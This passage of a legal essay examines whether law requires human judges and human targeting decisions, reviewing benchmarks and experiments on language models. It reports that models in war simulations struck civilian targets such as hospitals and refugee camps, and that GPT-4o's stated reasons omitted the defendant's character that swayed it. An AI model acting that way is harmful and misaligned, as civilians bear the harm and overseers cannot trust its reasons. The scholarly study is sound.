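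The Committee is stricter about crime, holding that any criminal conviction by a body that is not a tribunal violates Article 14. If a machine is not a tribunal, its guilty verdict therefore violates Article 14 even if the defendant can appeal. The European Court of Human Rights has made a similar distinction in cases about human decision-makers. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), it accepted that an administrative authority may fine a driver for a minor offence as long as the driver can challenge the fine in a proper court. Later that year, in *De Cubber v. Belgium*, it held that an ordinary criminal court must itself be impartial, even if a higher court can review its verdict. These cases suggest that a right of appeal is enough when a machine issues a speeding fine, but not when it convicts a driver of killing a pedestrian.

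Vos notes that appeal courts don't overturn a decision merely because they would have reached a different conclusion on the facts. If a human court showed the same deference to a machine, the machine's assessment of what was "reasonable" would usually stand. The reply therefore works only if the human hearing the appeal decides the case afresh.

Many people never appeal. Suppose software makes 100,000 benefit decisions and gets 4 per cent of them wrong. If a quarter of the 4,000 people affected appeal and win, 3,000 wrong decisions remain. The actual share may be lower than a quarter. Satterthwaite cites a 2019 survey in which less than a third of people with a legal problem had sought advice about it.

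Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows that successful appeals may not correct the system. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used automated averages of annual income to claim money back from more than 400,000 people on benefits. Members of the appeals tribunal found the method unlawful in individual cases, but the department kept using it for everyone else until it faced a case in the Federal Court. One wrong legal assumption in a program can therefore affect hundreds of thousands of people before an appeal stops it, although the scheme isn't simply an example of a machine's bad judgement, because humans designed and defended it.

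An appeal also comes too late when a decision takes effect at once and the harm can't be undone. A court can refund a fine, but no appeal can reverse a month already spent in prison or a death in an air strike.

### Do national rules amount to a general principle?

Establishing these rules as a general principle of law requires comparing national legal systems. In its 2023 draft conclusions, the UN's International Law Commission asked for a "wide and representative" comparison that includes different regions.

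*Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* (Farooqui, 2026), an article on a right to a human judge, finds that Europe, the United States and China are converging on human oversight of AI in court. The American evidence comes mainly from individual cases. In 2016, for instance, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let a sentencing judge consider a risk score from the program COMPAS, but not treat it as decisive. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff* cites Canadian guidelines that say judges should never delegate their decision-making authority to AI, and reports that in Brazil the judge remains responsible for the final decision. Deputat's thesis reports that many jurisdictions prohibit fully automated judgments in civil cases.

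These rules agree less than they seem to. Canada's guidelines address delegation itself, whereas under Brazil's rules a judge could remain responsible for a decision that a machine had in effect made. Much of the material is advice that courts can change without legislation. Many states have no rules on AI, and their lawmakers simply assumed that judges would be human. A supporter of extending the rule to courts could reply that every country's rules on appointing and dismissing judges already express a common principle. An opponent would call this an accident of history, as Kurosaki does with the human commander. National lawmakers have rarely had to choose between human and machine judges, so their silence should be treated as only weak evidence of a common principle.

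The case for the principle is weakest if it would require a human to make every decision with legal effect. German, Swedish and Australian law all permit fully automated decisions, Article 22 has broad exceptions, and the United Kingdom passed a law in 2025 that relaxes its own version of Article 22. The case would be stronger for a rule limited to open standards, because Germany already reserves discretion to officials, although Sweden's law makes no such distinction.

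The case is much stronger for criminal guilt and detention. None of the countries compared here lets software alone convict someone of a serious crime. The Covenant requires a judge or officer for people arrested on criminal charges, and CEPEJ requires full human intervention before a court takes away someone's liberty. A defensible principle might be that a state may not convict or imprison anyone unless a human judge has decided that the law permits it. An international court could not safely rely on this principle without firmer evidence from Africa, Asia and Latin America. The principle would also have to specify that signing a machine's verdict does not count as deciding.

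Applying this principle to weapons would need a separate argument, because the law of war lets soldiers kill enemy fighters without charge or trial. A rule that only a human may imprison someone therefore doesn't establish that only a human may decide to kill them in an attack. The principle could more easily apply to trials of prisoners of war, or to the detention of civilians on security grounds. The Fourth Geneva Convention already requires a court or administrative board to review the internment of foreign civilians, and a state that let software conduct that review would raise the same question about what counts as a court.

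## Whether machines, and the humans who review them, apply the law well

Górski argued in 2023 that AI could not properly examine the arguments in a complicated case. Jensen wrote in 2020 that machines might one day analyse an attack at least as well as people do. Researchers have since tried language models, the software behind chatbots, on both tasks.

### Knowing the law of war and keeping to it

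Language models answer questions about the written rules well. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the American military's law of war, rules of engagement and ethics regulation. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o scored highest, at 95.4 per cent, and even the weakest model, Mistral 7B, scored 81.1 per cent.

One question describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the expected harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. The two wrong answers are that any civilian death rules out the attack and that civilians have no protection. A model can get this right by recognising the proportionality rule, without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

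Models also refuse most requests that are openly unlawful. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a test in which eight models received 322 requests for help violating IHL, including requests for advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent, and GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more than 98 per cent.

Language models applied the law less well when they were trying to win a simulated war. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had six copies of the same model lead fictional countries through 14 turns of an air crisis. On each turn, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on objects with both military and civilian uses, such as bridges, and five on civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each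 of three models. LLaMA-3.1 chose at least one civilian target in 66.7 per cent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in 16.7 per cent.

In each simulation, six countries could each take three actions a turn for 14 turns, or 252 actions in total. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, or about 1.4 per cent of the actions available, and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. Half the actions on the models' list were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. The study also counts every strike on a commercial airport as a strike on a civilian target. An airport that military aircraft use can be a lawful target, though this does not excuse bombing a refugee camp. The study had no human players, so it can't show whether officers would have done better.

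GPT-4o's results are the most informative because it took all three tests. It answered 95 per cent of the doctrine questions correctly and refused nearly every openly unlawful request, yet it struck civilian targets in about a third of its simulations. Recognising a rule when asked about it seems easier than following it while pursuing another goal.

The models in Drinkall's study are now old. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine leading models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945. The scenarios include human shields, heritage sites and military targets beside protected buildings, and two military-law experts annotated each one. A model's compliance score is the share of legal constraints that its recommendations respected. The most advanced proprietary models maintained what Li and colleagues call "functional compliance", but they conclude that current models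 are not ready to act autonomously in high-stakes combat.

Small models that could run on equipment in the field did far worse, with violation rates of nearly 70 per cent. Compressing a model to fit such equipment also reduced its performance sharply. This weakens the case for letting a weapon act autonomously when jamming cuts its link to an operator. The weapon would have to rely on whatever model it can carry, so it may apply the law worst when no human can intervene.

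### The same cases before judges and models

Two experiments compare AI with humans. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The appeal closely follows the real case of a Yugoslav general who had supplied an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that the general had "specifically directed" this help towards the crimes.

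The experimenters varied the precedent, which was legally relevant, and the defendant's character, which arguably was not. Some judges received a precedent that required such proof, which favoured acquittal, and the others received one that did not require it. The defendant was either a remorseful man who had worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who had ridiculed the tribunal.

The defendant's character influenced the judges, who showed no significant tendency to follow the precedent. When the precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, only 40 per cent upheld the conviction, whereas GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs. Across 100 runs, GPT-4o's decisions varied with the precedent and hardly at all with the defendant's character. A group of 91 law students had decided much as GPT-4o did.

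GPT-4o still often departed from precedent. The study's regression implies that it upheld the conviction about three-quarters of the time when the precedent favoured acquittal, compared with 98 per cent when the precedent favoured conviction. It also worked from summaries, because the trial judgment was too long for it to process.

Posner and Saran posted the first version of this study in January 2025 and later repeated the experiment with newer models. Most of these, including Gemini 3 Pro, still decided more like the students than like the judges. GPT-4.1 tended to decide against the precedent at one randomness setting and with it at another.

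The second experiment used a more ordinary case. A passenger had suffered $750,000 worth of pain and disfigurement in a car accident, and the court had to decide whether to apply the law of Kansas, which capped such damages at $250,000, or that of Nebraska, which had no cap. Some of the 61 federal judges had to apply Wyoming's fixed rule, which selects the law of the place of the accident. The others had South Dakota's open standard, which selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The designers assumed that this meant the state where both parties lived. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same documents to GPT-5 in 200 runs and then tried other models.

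| Who decided | Decisions that matched the answer key |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult, so they would probably do better in a real court. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the general claim that AI cannot apply law to facts. Posner and Saran also found no invented law or faulty logic in GPT-5's written opinions.

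### Why an answer key cannot test an open standard

The judges' 52 per cent combines two very different results. Averaged over the versions of the case, they matched the key about 77 per cent of the time under Wyoming's fixed rule, but only about 45 per cent under South Dakota's standard. The answers that didn't match under the standard may not be mistakes. Posner and Saran doubt that it has only one correct answer, since the materials allowed judges to depart from the law of the parties' home state for several reasons. One judge gave that state little weight because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all been in Kansas. This counts as an error under the key, but another lawyer could call it a reasonable use of the standard.

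Many judges also seem to have avoided the cap on damages. They applied it in 31 per cent of cases, although the answer key required it in 46 per cent. If they thought it unjust to cut a badly injured woman's damages by $500,000, the open standard gave them more room to act on that view than the fixed rule did.

GPT-4.1 matched the answer key every time under South Dakota's standard and never under Wyoming's rule. It apparently always chose the law of the parties' home state, so its perfect score under the standard doesn't show that it weighed anything.

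The same difficulty would affect a test of proportionality. Suppose ten experienced commanders each assess 100 proposed strikes. They all agree on 60 and split six to four on each of the other 40. If an examiner treats the majority's view as correct, a machine that always predicts the majority scores 100. The average commander is in the minority on 16 strikes and scores 84. The machine has predicted commanders' opinions very well, but nothing shows that its answers on the 40 disputed strikes were better than the minority's.

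An examiner could avoid this by leaving out the disputed cases, but the test would then omit the judgements that the argument is about. Johns and colleagues had several people check a sample of their questions and removed those on which the checkers disagreed. That is sensible for a test of doctrine, but it means a high score is little evidence of how well a system handles cases where the law leaves room for disagreement. The *WARBENCH* scores have a related limit, because on proportionality questions they measure agreement with particular experts.

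Some aspects of judgement can still be tested without an answer key. A researcher can change a legally relevant fact to see whether the decision changes, then change an irrelevant one to see whether it stays the same. The war-crimes experiment did this by varying precedent and character. A researcher can also ask the same question repeatedly to check whether the answers are consistent. *Silicon Formalism* cites a 2025 study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which some older models gave inconsistent answers to identical legal questions in up to half of cases. Passing such tests is a minimum requirement, since a machine could weigh the right facts consistently and still give far too little weight to civilian lives.

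Predictions are much easier to check than legal judgements. New York law requires judges to base bail decisions on the risk that a defendant will flee. A 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Posner and Saran discuss, estimated that following a statistical model's predictions could reduce jailing by 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. Researchers can compare a prediction about a defendant with what the defendant later does, but no later event shows whether an expected number of civilian deaths was excessive.

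### What a human reviewer can add

None of these experiments had a human review the model's output before a decision, so they indicate which errors a reviewer would have to catch but don't measure how many of them a reviewer would notice.

The main worry is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Approval rates are a poor way to detect it. Suppose a system is right about 970 of 1,000 targets. An officer who finds every error approves 970, but so does one who rejects 30 targets at random and catches, on average, about one error. To tell these officers apart, an experimenter has to know where the errors are and count how many each officer finds. A comparison with officers who work without the machine would then show whether its recommendations make officers less careful.

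The time spent on each target is also hard to interpret. Two seconds is too short to weigh nine deaths against one gun, but an officer might spend two seconds confirming a judgement that a targeting cell took an hour to reach that morning. Another officer might spend 20 minutes checking coordinates and never consider civilian harm. A report of how long soldiers spent on each machine-generated target therefore also needs to include what they checked in that time and what other people had checked before them.

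Reading a system's reasons may not help reviewers much either. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide the war-crimes appeal as a legal realist, someone who gives weight to morality and policy as well as rules, it reached the same result as before and gave policy reasons for it. When they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, the defendant's character did affect its answers, but its reasons never mentioned this.

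The human judges' reasons have the same defect, since none of the judges mentioned sympathy. Three of the 31 wrote reasons that contradicted their decisions, which GPT-4o did not do in 100 runs. People who review automated decisions can make the same mistakes.

A reviewer who considers each decision separately can also miss a trend. Drinkall gave each kind of target a fixed casualty figure from past conflicts, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. Across the three models, the average figure for strikes on dual-use and civilian targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. An officer who compared each proposal only with the previous one might have found them all acceptable.

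People can review only what reaches them, which is a more basic limit. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) examines language-model agents that would combine data from drones, radar, intercepted messages and reports. Older software filters such data by priorities that someone programmed in advance. An agent could take an instruction in ordinary language, divide it into tasks, redirect sensors and decide when it had enough evidence.

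In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander believes that a hostage is in one of several trucks and asks the agent to work out which. The agent finds that three cameras picked up a little blue, which matches the hostage's clothing, and gives a probable answer. Suppose the commander then considers attacking a different truck. The agent has already decided which cameras to trust, what the blue patch means and when to stop looking. If it dismissed a glimpse of blue in the second truck as a faulty reading, the commander may not know that there is a hostage's life to weigh, and could apply the proportionality rule carefully and still get the wrong answer.

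Some of the agent's judgements are legal as well as factual. Davidovic imagines an agent that reads a report of enemy vehicles near a line of trees, connects it with heat readings from the previous night and flags a probable threat before any analyst has labelled the data. Treating the vehicles as a threat is close to classifying them as a military objective, which requires legal judgement. An officer still decides whether to approve a strike, but the agent may already have settled whether the vehicles are a military objective, and the strike's lawfulness depends on that.

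Davidovic concludes that such agents make human judgement ineffective in the parts of targeting where they operate, and so cannot meet the requirement of context-appropriate human judgement and control. Davidovic considers banning their use to combine data and manage battles, but rejects a ban as unrealistic.

One objection is that human analysts also interpret data before a commander sees it, as the targeting cell did for the pilot in Ekelhof's scenario. But a commander can ask an analyst what seemed odd or what they left out. Officers could check an agent's work in a similar way if it kept the interpretations it discarded, marked conflicts between sources and gave access to the original footage. Davidovic's conclusion may therefore not hold for systems that people have time to question. But armed forces want these agents largely for their speed, and an officer who went back through the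 footage would lose much of it.

The evidence about actual use is mixed. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Davidovic quotes, plans agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Its Defense Innovation Unit then announced a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. Both show what the Pentagon wants. Davidovic's main example is Anduril's battle-management platform, Lattice, but Davidovic knows of no public evidence that it relies on a language-model agent. Davidovic also writes that the 2026 war on Iran helped to expose how widely the American military uses language models, though this does not show how carefully people reviewed the models' output.

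### Which arguments would survive better machines

If machines made these judgements better than people, arguments based on machines' errors would be much weaker. Those arguments include Górski's about complicated cases and the ICRC's claim that only humans can reliably read a soldier's gestures. Górski's argument is already doubtful, at least for cases that a court decides on documents. The ICRC's claim is harder to dispute for now, because a court file gives a model most of the facts, whereas a weapon has to rely on its sensors for them.

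Other arguments do not depend on error rates. A society may want someone to answer for an attack however rarely attacks go wrong. A defendant may want another person to have understood what ten years in prison would mean. But error rates still determine how much harm comes from acting on these arguments. If the bail study is right, leaving bail decisions to judges alone means jailing many people who could safely go home, which is hard to reconcile with respect for their dignity. A non-delegation rule would let a judge reduce this harm by using the model's prediction while still making the decision, but some harm would remain whenever the judge departed from a correct prediction.

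The dignity argument is also weaker in war than in court, because families near a targeted power station get no hearing whether a commander or a program weighs their lives. Supporters of the argument can reply that a commander understands what it is to die and might hold back from an attack that the law permits. That reply is about restraint rather than dignity, and it depends on how commanders behave.

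Posner and Saran similarly defend human judges, suggesting that judges' willingness to depart from a rule, which looks like error in the experiments, may protect people from unjust results. They infer that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like the students, and professional judges are presumably better than students. This inference is shaky because professionals may be better at running a trial or assessing a witness without being better at this task. Posner and Saran also concede that there is no objective standard for saying who decided the appeal better.

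Discretion can also harm people. When the precedent favoured acquitting the unsympathetic defendant, the judges upheld the conviction 16 percentage points more often than GPT-4o did, though there were so few judges that this could be due to chance. A commander could also use discretion against civilians he or she dislikes. Armed forces could let machines block a strike but never approve one, so that commanders could still show mercy but would have less freedom to harm such civilians.

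A different argument concerns legitimacy. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) holds that any human or computer can put words on a page, but that legitimate legal interpretation takes "something more". Posner put the argument more plainly in an April 2026 lecture, saying of cases that could go either way, "I want a human to flip the coin so ..." (reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

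This argument is strongest for open standards, where the argument from accuracy is weakest. If the law does not determine whether nine deaths are excessive, being correct more often cannot justify letting a machine decide, so the question becomes who has the authority to choose. In a court, the judge is named and the reasons are published, and the losing side can dispute both. Commanders rarely explain their strikes in public. Posner's reason would apply to war only if someone outside the chain of command could find out who made the judgement and why.

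## Whether a customary rule is forming

A customary rule against delegation would bind even states that have not ratified Additional Protocol I, such as the United States, India, Israel and Türkiye, unless they objected while the rule was forming. Lawyers therefore require substantial evidence that such a rule exists.

### What counts as proof

In 2018 the UN's International Law Commission, a body of 34 elected legal experts, set out how to identify customary law in sixteen conclusions. Anyone who alleges a customary rule has to establish separately that states generally follow a practice and that they accept it as law. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not be old. Government statements and the conduct of armed forces both count as practice. Acceptance as law means that states act from a sense of legal right or obligation rather than from habit.

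In the leading case, *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969), Denmark and the Netherlands argued that West Germany had to accept seabed boundaries drawn by equidistance, a method in a 1958 convention that West Germany had not ratified. The International Court of Justice disagreed. The Court held that for the method to have become custom so soon after the convention, state practice had to be "extensive and virtually uniform", including among states "whose interests are specially affected". The two governments cited about fifteen boundaries that followed the method, but the Court found no evidence that the states concerned had used it because they felt legally obliged to.

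The states specially affected by autonomous weapons include the main developers and users, such as the United States, Russia, China, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine. The Commission cautions that "specially affected" does not mean powerful. A country whose civilians are exposed to these weapons has as much at stake as the country that builds them. Being a developer therefore does not give a state a veto over a rule, but a rule that most developers reject would hardly have representative support.

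A General Assembly resolution cannot create custom by itself, but it can be evidence of what states accept. The International Court of Justice weighed such evidence in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The Assembly had declared the use of these weapons unlawful in 1961, by 55 votes to 20 with 26 abstentions, and had often repeated this since. The Court held that resolutions with so many negative votes and abstentions showed deep concern but did not establish that states accepted the prohibition as law. The Assembly had also asked every year for a convention banning the use of nuclear weapons. The Court took those requests as a sign that much of the world wanted a ban, but did not infer that one already existed.

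A state's silence can count as acceptance, but only if the state was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A state that objects while a rule is forming can avoid being bound by it if it states its objection clearly, makes it known to other states and maintains it.

### What states have voted for

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. The first vote was 164 to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations summary of the meeting. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained.

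Later votes produced similar majorities. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) records 161 votes in favour, 3 against and 13 abstentions. The group's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports 156 in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions. In October 2026 the number in favour rose to 163, according to the title of the group's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

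These small changes mean little, because attendance varies. In 2023 the resolution received 164 votes in favour in committee and 152 in the full Assembly a few weeks later. In 2024 the total rose from 161 in committee to 166 in the Assembly. Podar (2024), in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, attributes the increase to "yes" votes from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. The full Assembly's vote in December 2025 was 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions. About 93 per cent of the states taking part, including those that abstained, voted in favour, compared with 54 per cent in the nuclear vote of 1961.

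By numbers alone, the votes on autonomous weapons are much less divided than those the Court considered in 1996. But the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) mentions the human role only in its preamble, where the Assembly stresses "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force" for reasons of responsibility, accountability and compliance with international law. The operative paragraphs ask for a comprehensive approach, call on the CCW's parties to finish their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations", and put the subject on the next year's agenda. A government could vote for all of this and still believe that the law lets a machine weigh civilian deaths. The preamble also recognises that new technologies could help to protect civilians better in certain circumstances, a point that Jensen or Kurosaki would endorse.

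The votes against are just as hard to interpret. Before the 2023 vote, Russia told the UN General Assembly First Committee that the draft was aimed at undermining the GGE. A year later, it gave much the same reason in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), which listed ten paragraphs it had voted against. Russia's objection to moving the subject from Geneva to New York does not show whether it thinks a human must judge an attack.

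Other votes on military AI in 2025 were closer to the pattern of 1996. A text demanding human control over nuclear weapons drew 44 abstentions and nine votes against. Six of the nine came from nuclear-armed states, according to the United Nations summary: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. A broader text on military AI passed the First Committee by 166 to 5, but the United States and Russia were among the five, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Court's concern with specially affected states applies here because those two countries have a large share of the world's military AI.

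### What governments said when they agreed

The GGE's report of 4 September 2026 is better evidence than any of the resolutions, because all the major military powers in the group joined the consensus and the text deals directly with control and human judgement. According to the United Nations transcript of the following week's meeting, the ICRC reads the report to mean that control and human judgement must be retained in the use of force, and that accountability for decisions involving autonomous weapons cannot be transferred to a machine.

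But consensus means only that nobody blocked the text, and governments can explain what they think they have agreed to. Before the adoption, according to the automatic record by UN Transcripts, Türkiye said it read every "must" in the report as referring to obligations that each state already had, and pointed out that it was not a party to Protocol I. It said its acceptance of those formulations was not "an acknowledgement that they reflect settled rules of customary international law". It added that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and did not require constant direct control. The Chair agreed to put the statement on the record.

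This is almost a textbook example of how to stop an agreed text from becoming evidence of custom, but Türkiye denied only that the report added anything to existing IHL. It took no position on whether existing IHL already requires a human to judge an attack. Someone who accepts the ICRC's reading of the law could therefore agree that the report set no new standard.

The other specially affected states were less explicit:

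| State | Position in September 2026 | What it suggests about custom |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Human control is important for complying with IHL, but states should choose its forms and methods; no new restrictions are needed | Accepts some control, rejects a common standard |
| United States | Welcomed the agreement on the need for control and human judgement in upholding IHL; wants more work on how existing rules apply | Accepts a human role in compliance, treats the details as unsettled |
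| India | Called the elements a strong foundation that builds on the guiding principles of 2019; wants further deliberation | Supports the principles, avoids describing them as law |
| Israel | The outcome "does not prejudge the nature" of the recommendations and possible elements | Reserves its position |
| China | Welcomed the consensus and supports developing rules for new technologies within the CCW | Open to new rules, gave no view on existing ones |

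In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control", but in September it praised the group for explaining "the necessity for control and human judgment in upholding compliance with IHL". "Necessity" could mean that the law requires both, or only that armed forces can't comply in practice without them. China's short statement is best read alongside its 2018 position paper, which described the weapons it wanted to ban very narrowly, as ones that operate with no human intervention throughout a task and that nobody can stop once they have started. A state can oppose such weapons and still build nearly everything that armed forces are likely to want.

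Some governments spoke up because they thought existing law went further than the report. Brazil complained that the final text did not recognise states' existing obligations under IHL, in particular the prohibition of weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated or limited. Panama stated that the elements are not binding and may not be interpreted in a way that conflicts with existing prohibitions. These statements make it harder to argue that states gave up a rule by letting the Chair delete it.

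Most of the other governments said nothing about custom, and their silence proves little either way. The group's mandate left the nature of the instrument open, and its recommendation to endorse the elements was "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Governments therefore had no particular reason to object to a sentence they disliked or to contradict Türkiye.

Support for a treaty is ambiguous too. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts more than 70 governments that see the group's text as a basis for negotiations. By November nearly 100 countries had backed talks on a binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). These governments may think no rule exists yet, but states also often write down rules they already regard as binding, because a written rule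 is clearer and easier to enforce. The ICRC's August 2026 paper describes the specific bans and limits it proposes as "additional and complementary to existing IHL", so support for its proposed ban on weapons that target people can't show that such a ban already exists.

Supporters' statements about the content of the rule are more revealing. In the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), delivered by Brazil, 42 states noted "growing convergence" around context-appropriate human judgement and control as a key principle. If they had believed the principle was already law, they would probably have said so. A year later, Mexico regretted that the final report did not define human judgement and control more clearly, and Norway said that the limits of acceptable autonomy still had to be decided.

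### What armed forces do, and why

Armed forces mostly keep people involved in attacks. Whether this counts towards a customary rule depends on their reasons.

The classic case on whether abstention shows a custom is *Lotus*, decided in 1927 by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice. The French steamer *Lotus* had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926 and sunk it, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France argued that states in Turkey's position had usually left such prosecutions to the country of the accused officer's ship. The judges replied that this would show a custom only if those states had abstained because they were conscious of a duty to do so. The same problem arose over nuclear weapons. No state had used one since 1945, but the nuclear powers said this was because the circumstances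 that might justify their use had not arisen. The International Court of Justice found states "profoundly divided" over whether non-use expressed a legal conviction.

Two navies might both require an officer to approve every shot a ship's missile defence fires at an aircraft. One tells its commanders that the software still mistakes airliners for bombers too often, and that they may switch to automatic mode once the error rate falls below a set level. It will probably drop the practice when the software improves. The other tells its commanders that the law of war requires a person to judge whether the aircraft is a military objective. Only the second navy's practice is evidence of a customary rule, because that navy treats human approval as a legal obligation.

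Public explanations often resemble the first navy's. In 2019 Florence Parly, then France's defence minister, said that France would not entrust life-or-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine beyond human control. She described such systems as contrary to French principles and of no operational interest to an army that respects international law. The second reason is close to a legal one, but it is not a claim that the law forbids them. The Pentagon requires appropriate human judgement through an internal directive. British policy from 2022 calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and accepts that setting a system's limits in advance may be enough. Policies like these are real practice, but a government that calls something policy usually wants to be able to change it.

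Military manuals are better evidence, because they tell soldiers what the law requires. They generally address their rules on attacks to people. Many, such as the British manual first published in 2004, date from before anyone needed to consider a machine that could assess proportionality. The American manual does cover autonomy. It states that the law of war doesn't prohibit autonomy in weapon systems, but also that the duties of distinction and proportionality apply to persons rather than to weapons, which supports a human role.

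Weapons already in service also count as practice. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that searches for radar signals and dives on their source, has been in use since the 1990s. Israel has sold it to countries including China, India, South Korea and Türkiye. Its users choose an area and a type of target, and nobody has to approve the particular radar. The United States pressed Israel in 2004 and 2005 over upgrading China's Harpies because it was worried about military technology reaching China. The human role does not seem to have been an issue. Several specially affected states have therefore long treated one judgement before launch as sufficient, at least for radars.

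Other episodes are too unclear to provide much evidence. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that Kargu-2 drones sent to Libya had been programmed to attack without a data connection to their operators, but it did not establish that a drone had chosen and attacked a person by itself. Governments can't be expected to react when they don't know what happened, so their silence does not show that they accept it.

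Weapons reviews could in principle be the best evidence. Article 36 of Protocol I requires parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, so a reviewer who examines an autonomous weapon has to decide what the human role must be. But only a minority of states are known to have a formal review procedure, and they seldom publish the results. Other states have to know about a practice before it can contribute to custom. States also disagree about the duty to review. In September, Türkiye insisted that each state conducts reviews according to its own obligations, and the United States said that the group still had to work out when and how to review modified systems.

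Governments' responses to accusations can show what they believe the law is. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state which defends apparently unlawful conduct by appealing to exceptions within a rule tends to confirm the rule. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers were approving targets in Gaza that an AI system called Lavender had generated, sometimes after about twenty seconds. The Israeli military told *The Guardian* that its systems were merely tools for analysts, who had to verify independently that targets met the definitions in international law, rather than replying that the law allows the reported practice. This response is evidence of a norm, because the military evidently thought it would look bad to have let a machine decide. It is weaker evidence that the military considered human verification a legal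 obligation, because it attributed the analysts' duty to its own directives.

### Humans remain responsible

The strongest candidate for a customary rule is that people and states remain responsible for what autonomous weapons do. Governments endorsed this in the 2019 guiding principles, most of the General Assembly supports it every year, and the GGE repeated it by consensus in its 2026 report. No specially affected state claims that using a machine would release it from responsibility. Practice is consistent with this, since courts try people and claims for reparation are made against states.

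A court would probably treat this rule as law already. It might not need a new custom to do so, because existing law holds states responsible for their armed forces and individuals responsible for war crimes they commit or order. Türkiye's disclaimer therefore has little effect here, since Türkiye would be responsible for its drones under these older rules even if the report created no obligation.

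However, the rule is of limited use to supporters of non-delegation. An army could let a weapon decide that nine deaths are acceptable and still comply with the rule by accepting full responsibility for the result.

### Some human control is required

A customary duty of human control is less certain, but the evidence for a minimal version is fairly good. Russia and the United States, which agree on little else in this area, both link a human role to compliance with IHL. France told the September meeting that the report reaffirms human control over autonomous systems, and Cuba insisted that no algorithm can replace the legal obligations of states and individuals. No major military power defends a weapon that would go into action without a person deciding to use it.

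States disagree about what the control consists of. Italy described the human element in the agreed text as something people exercise "directly or indirectly". Russia would leave the forms and methods of control to each state. If each state may decide what the duty requires, it is hard to see how a state could breach it.

In the *North Sea* case, the Court doubted that equidistance could become a general rule, partly because the convention made an exception for "special circumstances", whose meaning and scope remained controversial. "Context-appropriate" control is even more open, because the context determines the whole duty and not only an exception to it. A customary rule could still form, since IHL contains other open standards, such as proportionality. But states broadly agree on what proportionality compares, while they have not agreed whether an operator who set an eight-hour limit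 in the morning is still in control in the afternoon.

Current evidence probably supports, at most, a rule that a person must decide to use the weapon and must limit what it can do. The rule is better described as forming than as settled, because many states describe their own practice as policy and Türkiye expressly declined to accept the report's formulations as custom. Nearly every weapon now in service would satisfy the rule, including the munition over the orchards, but a future system that could start fighting without a person's decision would not.

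A state that wanted to remain outside such a rule would have to object to human control itself. Russia's statements don't do that. They call human control important, so Russia could hardly claim later to have consistently rejected it. At most, it could claim to have objected to any particular form of control.

### A human must make the legal assessment

The evidence for a customary rule about legal judgement itself depends on how strict the rule is.

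A modest version of the rule would require a person to judge, before using an autonomous weapon, whether that use is lawful. This version has more support than one might expect from the diplomatic argument over "control". The United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan disagree about treaties, but each puts a person in charge of that judgement at some point before the strike.

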